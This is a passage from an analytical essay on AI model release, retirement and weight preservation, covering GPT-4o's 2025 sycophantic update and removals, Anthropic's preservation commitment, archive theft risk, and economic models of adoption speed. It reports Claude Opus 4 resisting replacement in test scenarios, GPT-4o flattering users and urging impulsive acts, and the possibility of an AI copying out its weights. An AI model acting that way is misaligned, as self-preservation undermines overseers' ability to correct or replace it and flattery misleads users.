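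Defenders of openness also argue that withholding a model achieves little if similar ones are already public. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 judging an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Two cases give the argument some support. The replica of GPT-2 removed most of the reason to withhold the original. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched the disputed Fable 5 demonstration. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, is known for publishing its models' weights.

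But the argument can justify a long series of releases that nobody would have accepted as a single step. If each new open model is allowed to be 5 percent more dangerous than the last, ten releases can raise the danger by 63 percent, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Unlike a comparison with whatever is already public, a fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level guards against this.

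The argument also does not apply to the first developer to reach a new level, whose decision determines what is public. The value of withholding a model depends on how much others can fix before an equivalent appears. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It had found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, so even six months allows about 13 rounds of repairs.

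A developer can combine some advantages of both approaches by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later, when stronger models have replaced it. xAI did this in August 2025 with a Grok model from the previous year. While the model is hosted, the developer can see how people use and abuse it and can still change it. Users eventually get a copy that nobody can take away. But the developer sees only how people use the model with its safeguards in place, so it would still have to test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

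## GPT-4o and the storing of retired models

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so people could use the model only while OpenAI ran it. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its launch in May 2024. In 2025 OpenAI reversed two decisions about GPT-4o, each within days. It withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users, and it brought the model back after removing it. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again and did not bring it back.

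### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

The cause was OpenAI's training process, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI had also made several other changes that each looked beneficial alone, but it thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

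None of OpenAI's standard checks before launch measured flattery, and the results of its automatic behaviour tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

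The A/B test was a small staged release, but it was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. If people reward flattery, their ratings will favour a flattering model in both the test and training. Six weeks later, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attributes the withdrawal to a rise in content flags from automatic monitoring, which do not depend on whether users enjoy the answers.

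By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's personality or other behaviour, even when its metrics look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The new tests were in use by August, when OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5, a warmer personality and reported that sycophancy had not increased.

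The technical reversal was quick and nearly complete, but the effects on users were harder to reverse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the flattery led one in 100,000 of them to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, that would be 5,000 decisions, many of which a rollback could not undo. Nobody knows the true number, and OpenAI could not have found it from ratings.

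Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version was sound. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother is suing OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter. She alleges that the chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months. That period is far longer than the five days in April, so if the allegations are true, the version that OpenAI restored was also dangerous for some people.

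### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default. At the same time, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, its old conversations opened in the new model.

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Sam Altman soon promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* records its return to the model menu for all paying users on 12 August. Altman added that if OpenAI ever withdrew it, "we will give plenty of notice". The reversal was probably easy because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers through a separate service, the API.

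In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user, who had named the chatbot, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13 percent described depending on the model for work, often because the writer had spent months learning to get good results from it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most vocal users had lost but not how many others felt the same way.

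The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. Users' rights came up in 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15 percent of other posts. They came up in 52 percent of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced". With so few posts this is only suggestive, but it fits many subscribers' complaint that they had paid for a choice of models.

GPT-4o's return was only partial. People on the free plan, who had used it by default until 7 August, did not get it back. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI did this for safety reasons, but it meant that people who used GPT-4o for comfort might lose it during those conversations.

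OpenAI learned from the episode how people used GPT-4o from day to day, and OpenAI (2026) credits their feedback for changes to the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it could have learned much of this with less disruption by making GPT-5 the default and leaving GPT-4o in the menu for a while. A developer can withdraw a model in stages, just as it can release one in stages, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4o after the protest.

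### Retirement from ChatGPT in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative skill that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and 0.1 percent of that is more than 700,000 people. The number would be smaller if OpenAI counted only people who used ChatGPT on a given day. The 0.1 percent figure understates demand, because only paying users had been able to pick GPT-4o since August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice.

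Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* reports that more than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep the model. In a press release, campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI gave only 15 days' notice after Altman had promised plenty. The complaint about notice has merit, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have given longer notice for other models.

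| Model withdrawn | Date of withdrawal | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT, first time) | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 3 (API) | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT, second time) | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 (ChatGPT) | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 (ChatGPT) | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (API) | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |

Until 3 April, business customers could still use GPT-4o in the custom chatbots they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use GPT-4o through the API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

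The GPT-4o available through the API is not quite the model that people were trying to save. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT many times, and in February 2026 it shut off the API version that followed those updates. Wu points out that the newest fixed version available to developers dates from November 2024. A user who had grown attached to the GPT-4o of late 2025 therefore cannot get it back through the API.

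Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the February retirement. In 46 percent of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted access to the model. They asked for long-term preservation, such as an archive or published weights, in only 3.5 percent. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and has so far checked only some of the classifications against human judgement, so these percentages are approximate.

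Only about 2 percent of posts in the campaign were mainly about moving to another model. In 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing else was equivalent. OpenAI had judged its newer models good enough to replace GPT-4o, but many of these users disagreed with the company about what a replacement had to do.

### Whether attachment counts for or against a model

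Some critics see the protest as a reason to retire GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the view that the model catered to users' preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely to cause unhealthy emotional reliance. On this view, the users' distress is a symptom of the harm, and keeping the model would prolong it.

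Many users reported the opposite, that GPT-4o had eased their anxiety or depression. Both accounts could be true of different people, and the posts do not show how common each experience was. More data would help answer that question, but it would not help decide whether OpenAI ought to protect the comfort people get from a machine.

Even if the critics are right, their argument supports ending the attachment but doesn't support ending it abruptly. OpenAI could have closed GPT-4o to new users and given existing ones several months to leave. That would have left some vulnerable people exposed to harm for longer, but a sudden loss can also harm people who rely heavily on a model.

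Withdrawal therefore also does permanent harm. OpenAI could put GPT-4o back in the menu within days, as it did in August 2025, but it could not give people back the work they lost or the months they spent adjusting. It could not easily restore their trust either. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the August removal a product and trust crisis. Reversal also gets harder with time after a withdrawal, as it does after a release. OpenAI moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models, and people have since built new habits around those models, so a return in 2027 would suit fewer of them than the return in the first week did.

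### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

A developer that stops running a model can still preserve it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The stated aim is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

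Anthropic gave four reasons for storing its retired models. Some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers want to compare old models with new ones. There is also a safety reason, since some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival, usually by ethical means, but took more worrying steps when the scenario left it no other option. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

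The reasons differ in strength. The cases for users and for research need no assumptions about what goes on inside a model. The safety argument depends on future models knowing about the promise, believing it and behaving better as a result, and Anthropic offered no evidence that they do. The welfare argument fits option value best, because if later research showed that deleting a model had wronged it, nobody could put that right without the weights. But it is hard to say when such research might give an answer, or whether any experiment could.

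Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences about future models. It keeps the transcript with the weights but does not promise to act on the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for those users.

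Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and to developers who ask for it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. Opus 3 had also asked in its interview for somewhere to share "musings and reflections", so Anthropic set up a newsletter in which it would publish an essay each week for at least three months. Staff review the essays and may veto one, but do not edit them.

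The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* shows its doubts about this in its title. Anthropic accepts that interviews are an imperfect guide, because the answers depend on the setting and on whether the model believes the interview is genuine. Anthropic also trained the model it is questioning. When Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with retirement, that answer may have reflected its training more than any settled preference, and it would be a mistake to treat it as consent.

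Opus 3 is the exception so far. Anthropic retired seven more models between February and November 2026 and made no general promise to keep them in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a retired model will fail, and says only that Anthropic hopes to make past models public again "at some point". Claude Opus 4.1 was retired exactly a year after its release, so a user who becomes attached to a model may have to start again with a new one every year or so.

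OpenAI evidently kept the weights of GPT-4o in August 2025, since it was able to restore the model, but that did not commit it to keeping them in future. OpenAI defines "shutdown" for developers as when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, which leaves open what happens to the weights. Google's cloud service and Amazon's Bedrock set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they sell, so a model can remain available on one service after another has retired it. These schedules only postpone the end of access, whereas publishing the weights, as xAI did with an old Grok model, would prevent it.

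### Why storing is cheap and running is not

Developers keep the size of their models secret, but a retired model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. At a cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $480 a year.

Running the model requires keeping the same weights in the memory of specialised chips. Sixteen chips with 192 gigabytes each would hold one copy and leave some memory for computation. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, they cost about $420,000 a year, almost 900 times as much as storage, even if nobody uses the model.

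Millions of people share this cost for a popular model, but a retired model's chips sit idle most of the time. Ten retired models would need ten sets of chips, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to their number. Chips were also scarce when GPT-4o came back in August 2025, and OpenAI restricted the larger GPT-4.5 to its most expensive individual plan "due to GPUs".

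Engineers are the other main expense, because the software that runs a model changes constantly and they have to make sure each change still works with every old model. Freezing the old software avoids some of this work, but only until a security flaw needs fixing or the chips wear out and their replacements work differently.

People who want more than storage can reasonably reply that subscriptions could pay for the chips. At $20 a month, or $240 a year, about 1,750 subscribers who would otherwise cancel could pay for all sixteen, though not for the engineers or the extra chips needed for heavy use. A developer could also run an old model only at set times. Four hours a week would cost around $10,000 a year in chips, which might satisfy researchers but would be little use to someone who wants to talk to the model every evening.

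The priced version of the rule gives different answers for storing a model and for keeping it constantly available to the public. In this example, twenty years of storage would cost about $10,000. If there were a 1 percent chance that someone would need the model in that time, storage would be worthwhile as long as meeting that need was worth at least $1 million. The case for constant public access depends much more on how many people want it and how much they would pay, and it will fail for many models.

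### What stored weights leave out

Archiving a model's weights keeps it possible to run the model again, but gives nobody access in the meantime. Most #keep4o users mainly wanted access, and from their side a stored model is hard to tell apart from a deleted one.

The weights are also only part of what people used. When OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on that Sunday night in April 2025, GPT-4o's behaviour changed although its weights had not. ChatGPT also supplied the model with memories of earlier conversations, and by September other software was choosing which model replied. To bring back the GPT-4o a user knew, OpenAI would need the right version of the weights, the instructions and software of that month, and the user's history. A promise to preserve a "model" should specify which versions it covers and whether it includes the system around them.

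Storing GPT-4o's weights also does not compensate subscribers who built a business or a routine around the model and relied on continued access to it. Longer notice and help with moving to another model would do more for them, and both are cheap. When Sonnet 3.6 was interviewed before its retirement, it also asked for more support for users of models being retired.

Anthropic's promise might end if the company failed or another firm bought it, which is when the archive would be most at risk. Anthropic could strengthen the promise by naming an outside custodian, such as a national library or a research institute, to take over the weights. It could also make the promise legally binding, since AI developers have withdrawn other voluntary pledges, including pledges to pause.

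### The risk that someone steals the archive

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström accepts much of the case for keeping weights but argues that Anthropic should not have promised to keep them, because in a plausible emergency it ought to break that promise. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after releasing it. If Anthropic found that a model already in use was extremely good at designing biological weapons, it would need to shut the model down at once. Häggström argues that keeping the weights might then be reckless, because criminals could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

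He also rejects the safety argument. He thinks a company should never have deployed an AI if it has to adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke that AI into dangerous behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the decision to deploy, but it gives little guidance to a company that has already done so.

If there were a one-in-10,000 chance each year that someone would steal a dangerous model from an archive and do $10 billion of damage with it, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, about 2,000 times the storage bill. The probability and the damage figure are both guesses, but they suggest that security could easily become the main cost of an archive.

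For most retired models, the risk is much smaller. A thief gains little from an old model, such as Opus 3 from March 2024, once better ones are free to download. An archived model can also be safer than a running one, because a company can keep it on an offline disk, whereas a running model sits on many connected machines. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested storing a dangerous model offline for a limited period so that researchers could find out what had gone wrong, and then deleting it.

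That suggestion would fix most of what is wrong with the promise. Anthropic could keep the weights of ordinary models indefinitely but make an exception for any model whose theft could cause a catastrophe, and someone outside the company could share in the decision to delete. Deletion would be permanent and would destroy evidence about how the dangerous ability arose, but keeping the weights would risk a theft that also couldn't be undone.

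## How fast AI should spread through an economy

OpenAI could put GPT-4o back on its menu within days because it still had the model and the computers to run it. A bank, school or hospital that has rebuilt its work around AI cannot go back so easily, especially after dismissing the people who knew the old methods. Governments therefore have to decide how quickly AI should spread without yet knowing how much harm it will do. Economists have given conflicting advice, largely because they disagree about whether society can discover the harms by waiting or only by using the technology.

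### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed students' learning.

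If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date. Each year without one makes it less likely that the danger exists, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Until then a sector can switch freely, so a planner only has to compare this year's gain with this year's risk. The sector should use the new technology if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

- Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left-hand side is the extra output this year.
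- μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself. Together they give the chance of a disaster this year.
- η is the chance that the sector will be stuck with the new technology after a disaster.
- The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector. It gives up the old technology's output, which grows at rate gₒ, and suffers damage δ for each unit of Qₙ, partly offset by the output α. This net damage grows at rate gₙ. The discount rate ρ converts both losses to present values.

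Suppose the old technology produces 1 a year and the new one 1.2, with α at 1 and δ at 2. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A stuck sector would lose 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 in output and 1.2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 60 in net damage, or 85 in total. If the planner puts the chance of danger at 30 percent and λ is 0.1, the chance of a disaster this year is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent.

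| Chance of being stuck | Gain this year | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.275 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.1275 | Adopt |

The two rows differ only in how reversible adoption is, and that alone determines whether the planner should adopt. The planner should adopt if the chance of being stuck is below about 8 percent. If a rule that made firms keep their old systems in working order cut that chance from 50 to 5 percent, it would be worth up to 0.0725 this year, because the gain would then exceed the expected loss by that amount.

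If the chance of being stuck is 50 percent, the sector should wait about 13 years. If no disaster has come by then, the planner's belief in the danger will have fallen from 30 percent to about 11 percent, and the new technology will produce about 55 percent more than the old one. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from option value.

A private firm may not wait as long, because it bears only part of the damage. Suppose the chance of being stuck is 20 percent. Society's expected loss is 0.51, so the sector should wait. A firm that bears only half of the damage has an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than the gain of 0.2, so it adopts. A tax of 0.36 a year on using the technology would make the firm face the full loss.

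A single tax rate for the whole economy may not be enough. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies, so the most dangerous sectors may have the strongest incentive to adopt AI. A uniform tax can slow adoption in every sector, but it cannot change which sectors adopt first. They therefore also consider banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it.

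### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it later. In the example with a 5 percent chance of being stuck, suppose the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3. The net damage to a stuck sector doubles from 60 to 120, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate halves. The expected loss rises from 0.1275 to 0.2175, which is more than the gain of 0.2, so a sector that should have adopted immediately should wait instead.

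There are two reasons to delay adoption when a technology is improving quickly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress makes the damage grow faster. And most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so society gives up little by starting a few years late.

In an example for the whole economy, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous, a 50 percent chance that a sector will be stuck with the technology, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Their formula also implies that the first sectors should adopt after about 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, but after only 9 at the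 faster one. A fast-improving technology soon becomes too useful to keep out of the safest sectors, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

These results depend on the damage being larger than the output of the sector that causes it. If the damage is smaller, a stuck sector still produces something of value, and continued progress will eventually make the new technology the better choice even after a disaster. In that case, faster progress favours faster adoption. Many uses of AI, such as drafting advertisements, probably belong in this group. The 40 and 60 years are therefore of little use for deciding how fast most firms should move, and they depend on values for danger and damage that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman advise interpreting their conclusions with caution.

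### If only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a draft of an article published in 2025, Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if the danger becomes apparent only through real use.

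His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The discount factor β is the value today of a unit of benefit in the second period. In the example below, *b* is 1, *d* is 2.5 and β is 0.9.

If nobody can learn anything, adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* in each period. This is positive if μ is below *b*/*d*, or 40 percent.

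Now suppose that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and that society can then withdraw the technology at no cost. It keeps the technology only if it is harmless, so adoption is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

This is positive if μ is below (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*) = 1.9/3.4, or about 56 percent. (The draft mistakenly has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 119 percent.) At a harm probability of 50 percent, society expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.45 in the second. It accepts the first-period loss to find out whether the technology is harmful.

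The result changes if society cannot undo adoption. Let *x* be the share of the economy that adopts in the first period. In Gans's model, *x* is also the chance that a harmful technology reveals itself in time. If it does, the early adopters are stuck with it and everyone else stays out. If no harm appears, everyone adopts. The value is then

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. With probability *x*, early adopters reveal the danger and so save the share 1 − *x* that has not yet adopted. If everyone adopts at once, learning has no value because nobody is left to save. Full adoption is therefore best only if μ is below *b*/[*d* + β(*d* − *b*)] = 1/3.85, or about 26 percent.

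Above that point, it is better for only part of the economy to adopt AI first. The best share falls from about 81 percent when the chance of harm is 30 percent to 50 percent when it is 40 percent. Gans's draft recommends some irreversible adoption until the chance of harm reaches 49.6 percent, but he checked only that expansion would make sense after good news. Partial adoption is better than adopting nothing, which is worth zero, only until the chance of harm reaches about 44 percent. At Gans's cutoff, partial adoption would lose about 0.15.

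| Situation | Highest chance of harm at which adoption is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 40% |
| Use reveals the harm, and society can withdraw the technology | 56% |
| Use reveals the harm, society cannot withdraw it, and everyone adopts at once | 26% (above this, partial adoption is better) |
| Use reveals the harm, society cannot withdraw it, and part of the economy goes first | 44% |

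In Gans's model, reversibility is thus a reason to adopt AI faster, since a society that can withdraw a technology can risk trying it. By the same results, the possibility that adoption is irreversible is a reason to delay. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary by Economic Policy, which published the article, therefore goes too far when it says that learning from real use leaves "no reason to delay".

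It is also optimistic to assume that withdrawal is free. If undoing full adoption cost 0.5 in the second period, the 56 percent limit would fall to 49 percent. At a cost of 1.5, it would fall to 40 percent, the same as with no learning, because withdrawal would then cost as much as putting up with the harm. The case for rapid adoption is therefore strongest for uses that people can stop at little cost, and it weakens as people come to rely on them.

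### Which kind of learning fits AI

The two models give different advice mainly because they assume different things about learning, so it matters which assumption is closer to the truth. Developers can discover many dangers before release, such as a model's ability to find software flaws or help someone make a weapon. Gans argues that laboratory tests reveal much less about how people will change their behaviour once a technology is widespread. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but later change how people argue across a whole society.

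Schools are a particularly difficult case. Gans observes that AI could discourage students by making their work hard to assess, but could also give them one-to-one tutoring, and the combined effect would be difficult to predict in a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of adoption that may be impossible to reverse. If both are right, schools can learn about the harm only by using a technology they may be unable to remove afterwards. Partial adoption works best in this situation. An education ministry could let schools in some districts use AI freely and keep it out of schools in others for several years, though students would still use it at home.

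The best size for such a trial depends on how much a small one can reveal. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow the chance of a clear result to rise quickly at first and then more slowly as a trial grows. If the chance rises with the square root of the trial's size, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee a clear result has a 50 percent chance of producing one, compared with 25 percent in Gans's model. Using the square root in Gans's irreversible example, where the chance of harm is 40 percent, reduces the best share of early adopters from a half to a third.

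Gans (2024) reached a similar practical conclusion in a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which argued against pausing development and for more small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. But small experiments can miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. For example, a trial in ten schools cannot show what happens to employers' trust in exam results when every school uses AI.

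### Choosing without probabilities

All of these results depend on a probability of harm, which people disagree about under deep uncertainty. Maximin and minimax regret don't require this probability. Maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, while minimax regret compares the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight.

In the same example, suppose society can only adopt the technology fully now or never adopt it. If the technology is harmless, adoption brings 1 now and 0.9 later. If it is harmful, society loses 1.5 now, then withdraws the technology if it can and otherwise loses a further 1.35 later.

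| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, with withdrawal possible | 1.9 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adopt, with withdrawal impossible | 1.9 | −2.85 | 2.85 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

A planner who follows minimax regret adopts the technology if withdrawal is possible, because the maximum regret from adopting is then 1.5, compared with 1.9 from refusing. If withdrawal is impossible, the maximum regret from adopting is 2.85, so the planner refuses. This is close to how many people talk about reversible choices, and it doesn't require agreement about the odds. But with only two choices and two possible states of the world, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming even odds. Someone confident that the chance of harm is 70 percent has little reason to accept that answer.

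Under minimax regret, adding a third choice can also change the ranking of the other two. Suppose a minister proposes a crash programme that would bring 3 if AI is harmless and lose 5 if it is harmful. The programme has a largest regret of 5, so the planner rejects it. However, refusing AI could now mean missing out on 3 instead of 1.9, so its largest regret rises to 3. Irreversible adoption still has a largest regret of 2.85 and becomes the recommended choice. Anyone who controls the list of options could therefore get a permanent commitment recommended by adding a reckless proposal that nobody would accept.

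A planner who follows maximin refuses the technology in both cases, because refusal never brings less than zero. Maximin's ranking of two choices does not depend on the other options available, but it depends heavily on whether the planner assumes that refusal is safe. Suppose that refusing AI could bring a loss of 2, perhaps because foreign criminals use it to attack banks that cannot use it to defend themselves. If adoption would avoid that loss, its worst outcome is still −1.5 when withdrawal is possible, so maximin now favours adoption. When withdrawal is impossible, the worst outcome of adoption is −2.85, so maximin still favours refusal.

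Adding a sensible option, such as waiting for a test, can help. Suppose a laboratory could establish within one period whether the technology is harmful. Waiting for its result would bring 0.9 if the technology is harmless and zero if it is harmful. The largest regret from waiting is then only 1, so a planner using minimax regret would wait even if adoption were reversible. Under maximin, waiting only ties with never adopting, because both have a worst outcome of zero, even though waiting can turn out better and never turns out worse. A regulator using either rule should therefore look for trials and safeguards before comparing adoption with refusal.

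### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Most governments face both kinds of learning at once, and companies usually know more about their technology than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm and the regulator both learn as the scale increases and as time passes, but the firm may learn more. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it either suffers less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

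Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator uses only what it knows to work out how far it would scale the technology if it ran the firm itself, and sets a cap at that level. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator can raise the cap after good news and hold it steady after bad news, but it cannot lower the cap, because in this model nobody can undo what the firm has already done.

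They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may learn and however much it likes to gamble. No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own choice, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not. The speed limit guarantees at least that result, because the firm can depart from the regulator's choice only by going more slowly. A firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only when its information is bad enough that society would want it to.

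Suppose that society gains 1 from one more step in scale if the technology is safe and loses 1.5 if it is harmful. Society should take the step if the chance of harm is below 40 percent. The firm also gains 1 if the technology is safe but loses only 0.5 if it is harmful, so it is willing to take the step if the chance of harm is below 67 percent. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30 percent and allows the step, which it expects to be worth 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 to society.

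The firm's private information can raise the expected value to society but cannot lower it. Suppose the firm has a one-in-five chance of learning that the risk is 70 percent, and otherwise learns that it is 20 percent. It will hold back if the risk is 70 percent, which raises the expected value to society from 0.25 to 0.4. If the firm is instead equally likely to learn that the risk is 10 or 50 percent, it goes ahead either way and the expected value stays at 0.25. Stopping at 50 percent would have been better for society, but the regulator's estimate already allowed for that possibility.

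The hard limit matters most when the regulator is pessimistic. Suppose the regulator estimates a 70 percent chance of harm, so society should not take the step. A firm with the same belief would not take it either, even without a cap. But suppose the firm runs tests that have a one-quarter chance of showing that the technology is certainly harmful, and otherwise lower the estimated chance of harm to 60 percent.

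| What the firm learns | What it does without a cap | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops | 0 |
| A little | Goes ahead three times in four | −0.375 |
| Everything | Goes ahead only if the technology is safe | 0.3 |

Society does worse when the firm learns a little than when it learns nothing, because a little learning makes the firm just confident enough to gamble. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this "weak optimism" and show that it can turn a small difference between the firm's attitude to risk and society's into very large losses. They think it is likely wherever harms are rare and extreme, since a firm grows more confident with each month that passes without a catastrophe. The cap prevents the loss of 0.375, but it also gives up the gain of 0.3 that society would get if the firm knew everything, because it sometimes stops a firm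 that has good reason to go ahead.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through, provided there are finitely many levels of scale. Under some other policies, a firm could stop early to persuade the regulator to offer easier terms. Under a speed limit, stopping early signals bad news, so the regulator has no reason to reward it.

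### What a speed limit still needs

The guarantee covers the regulator's ignorance about the firm but not about the technology. To calculate the cap, the regulator needs its own estimates of the probability of harm, the value of the benefits, the cost of the damage, and what it will learn as the technology grows. In the example, a regulator that puts the chance of harm at 30 percent allows the step and one that puts it at 70 percent forbids it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not offer a way to choose between these probabilities, so people who disagree about AI would still disagree about the cap.

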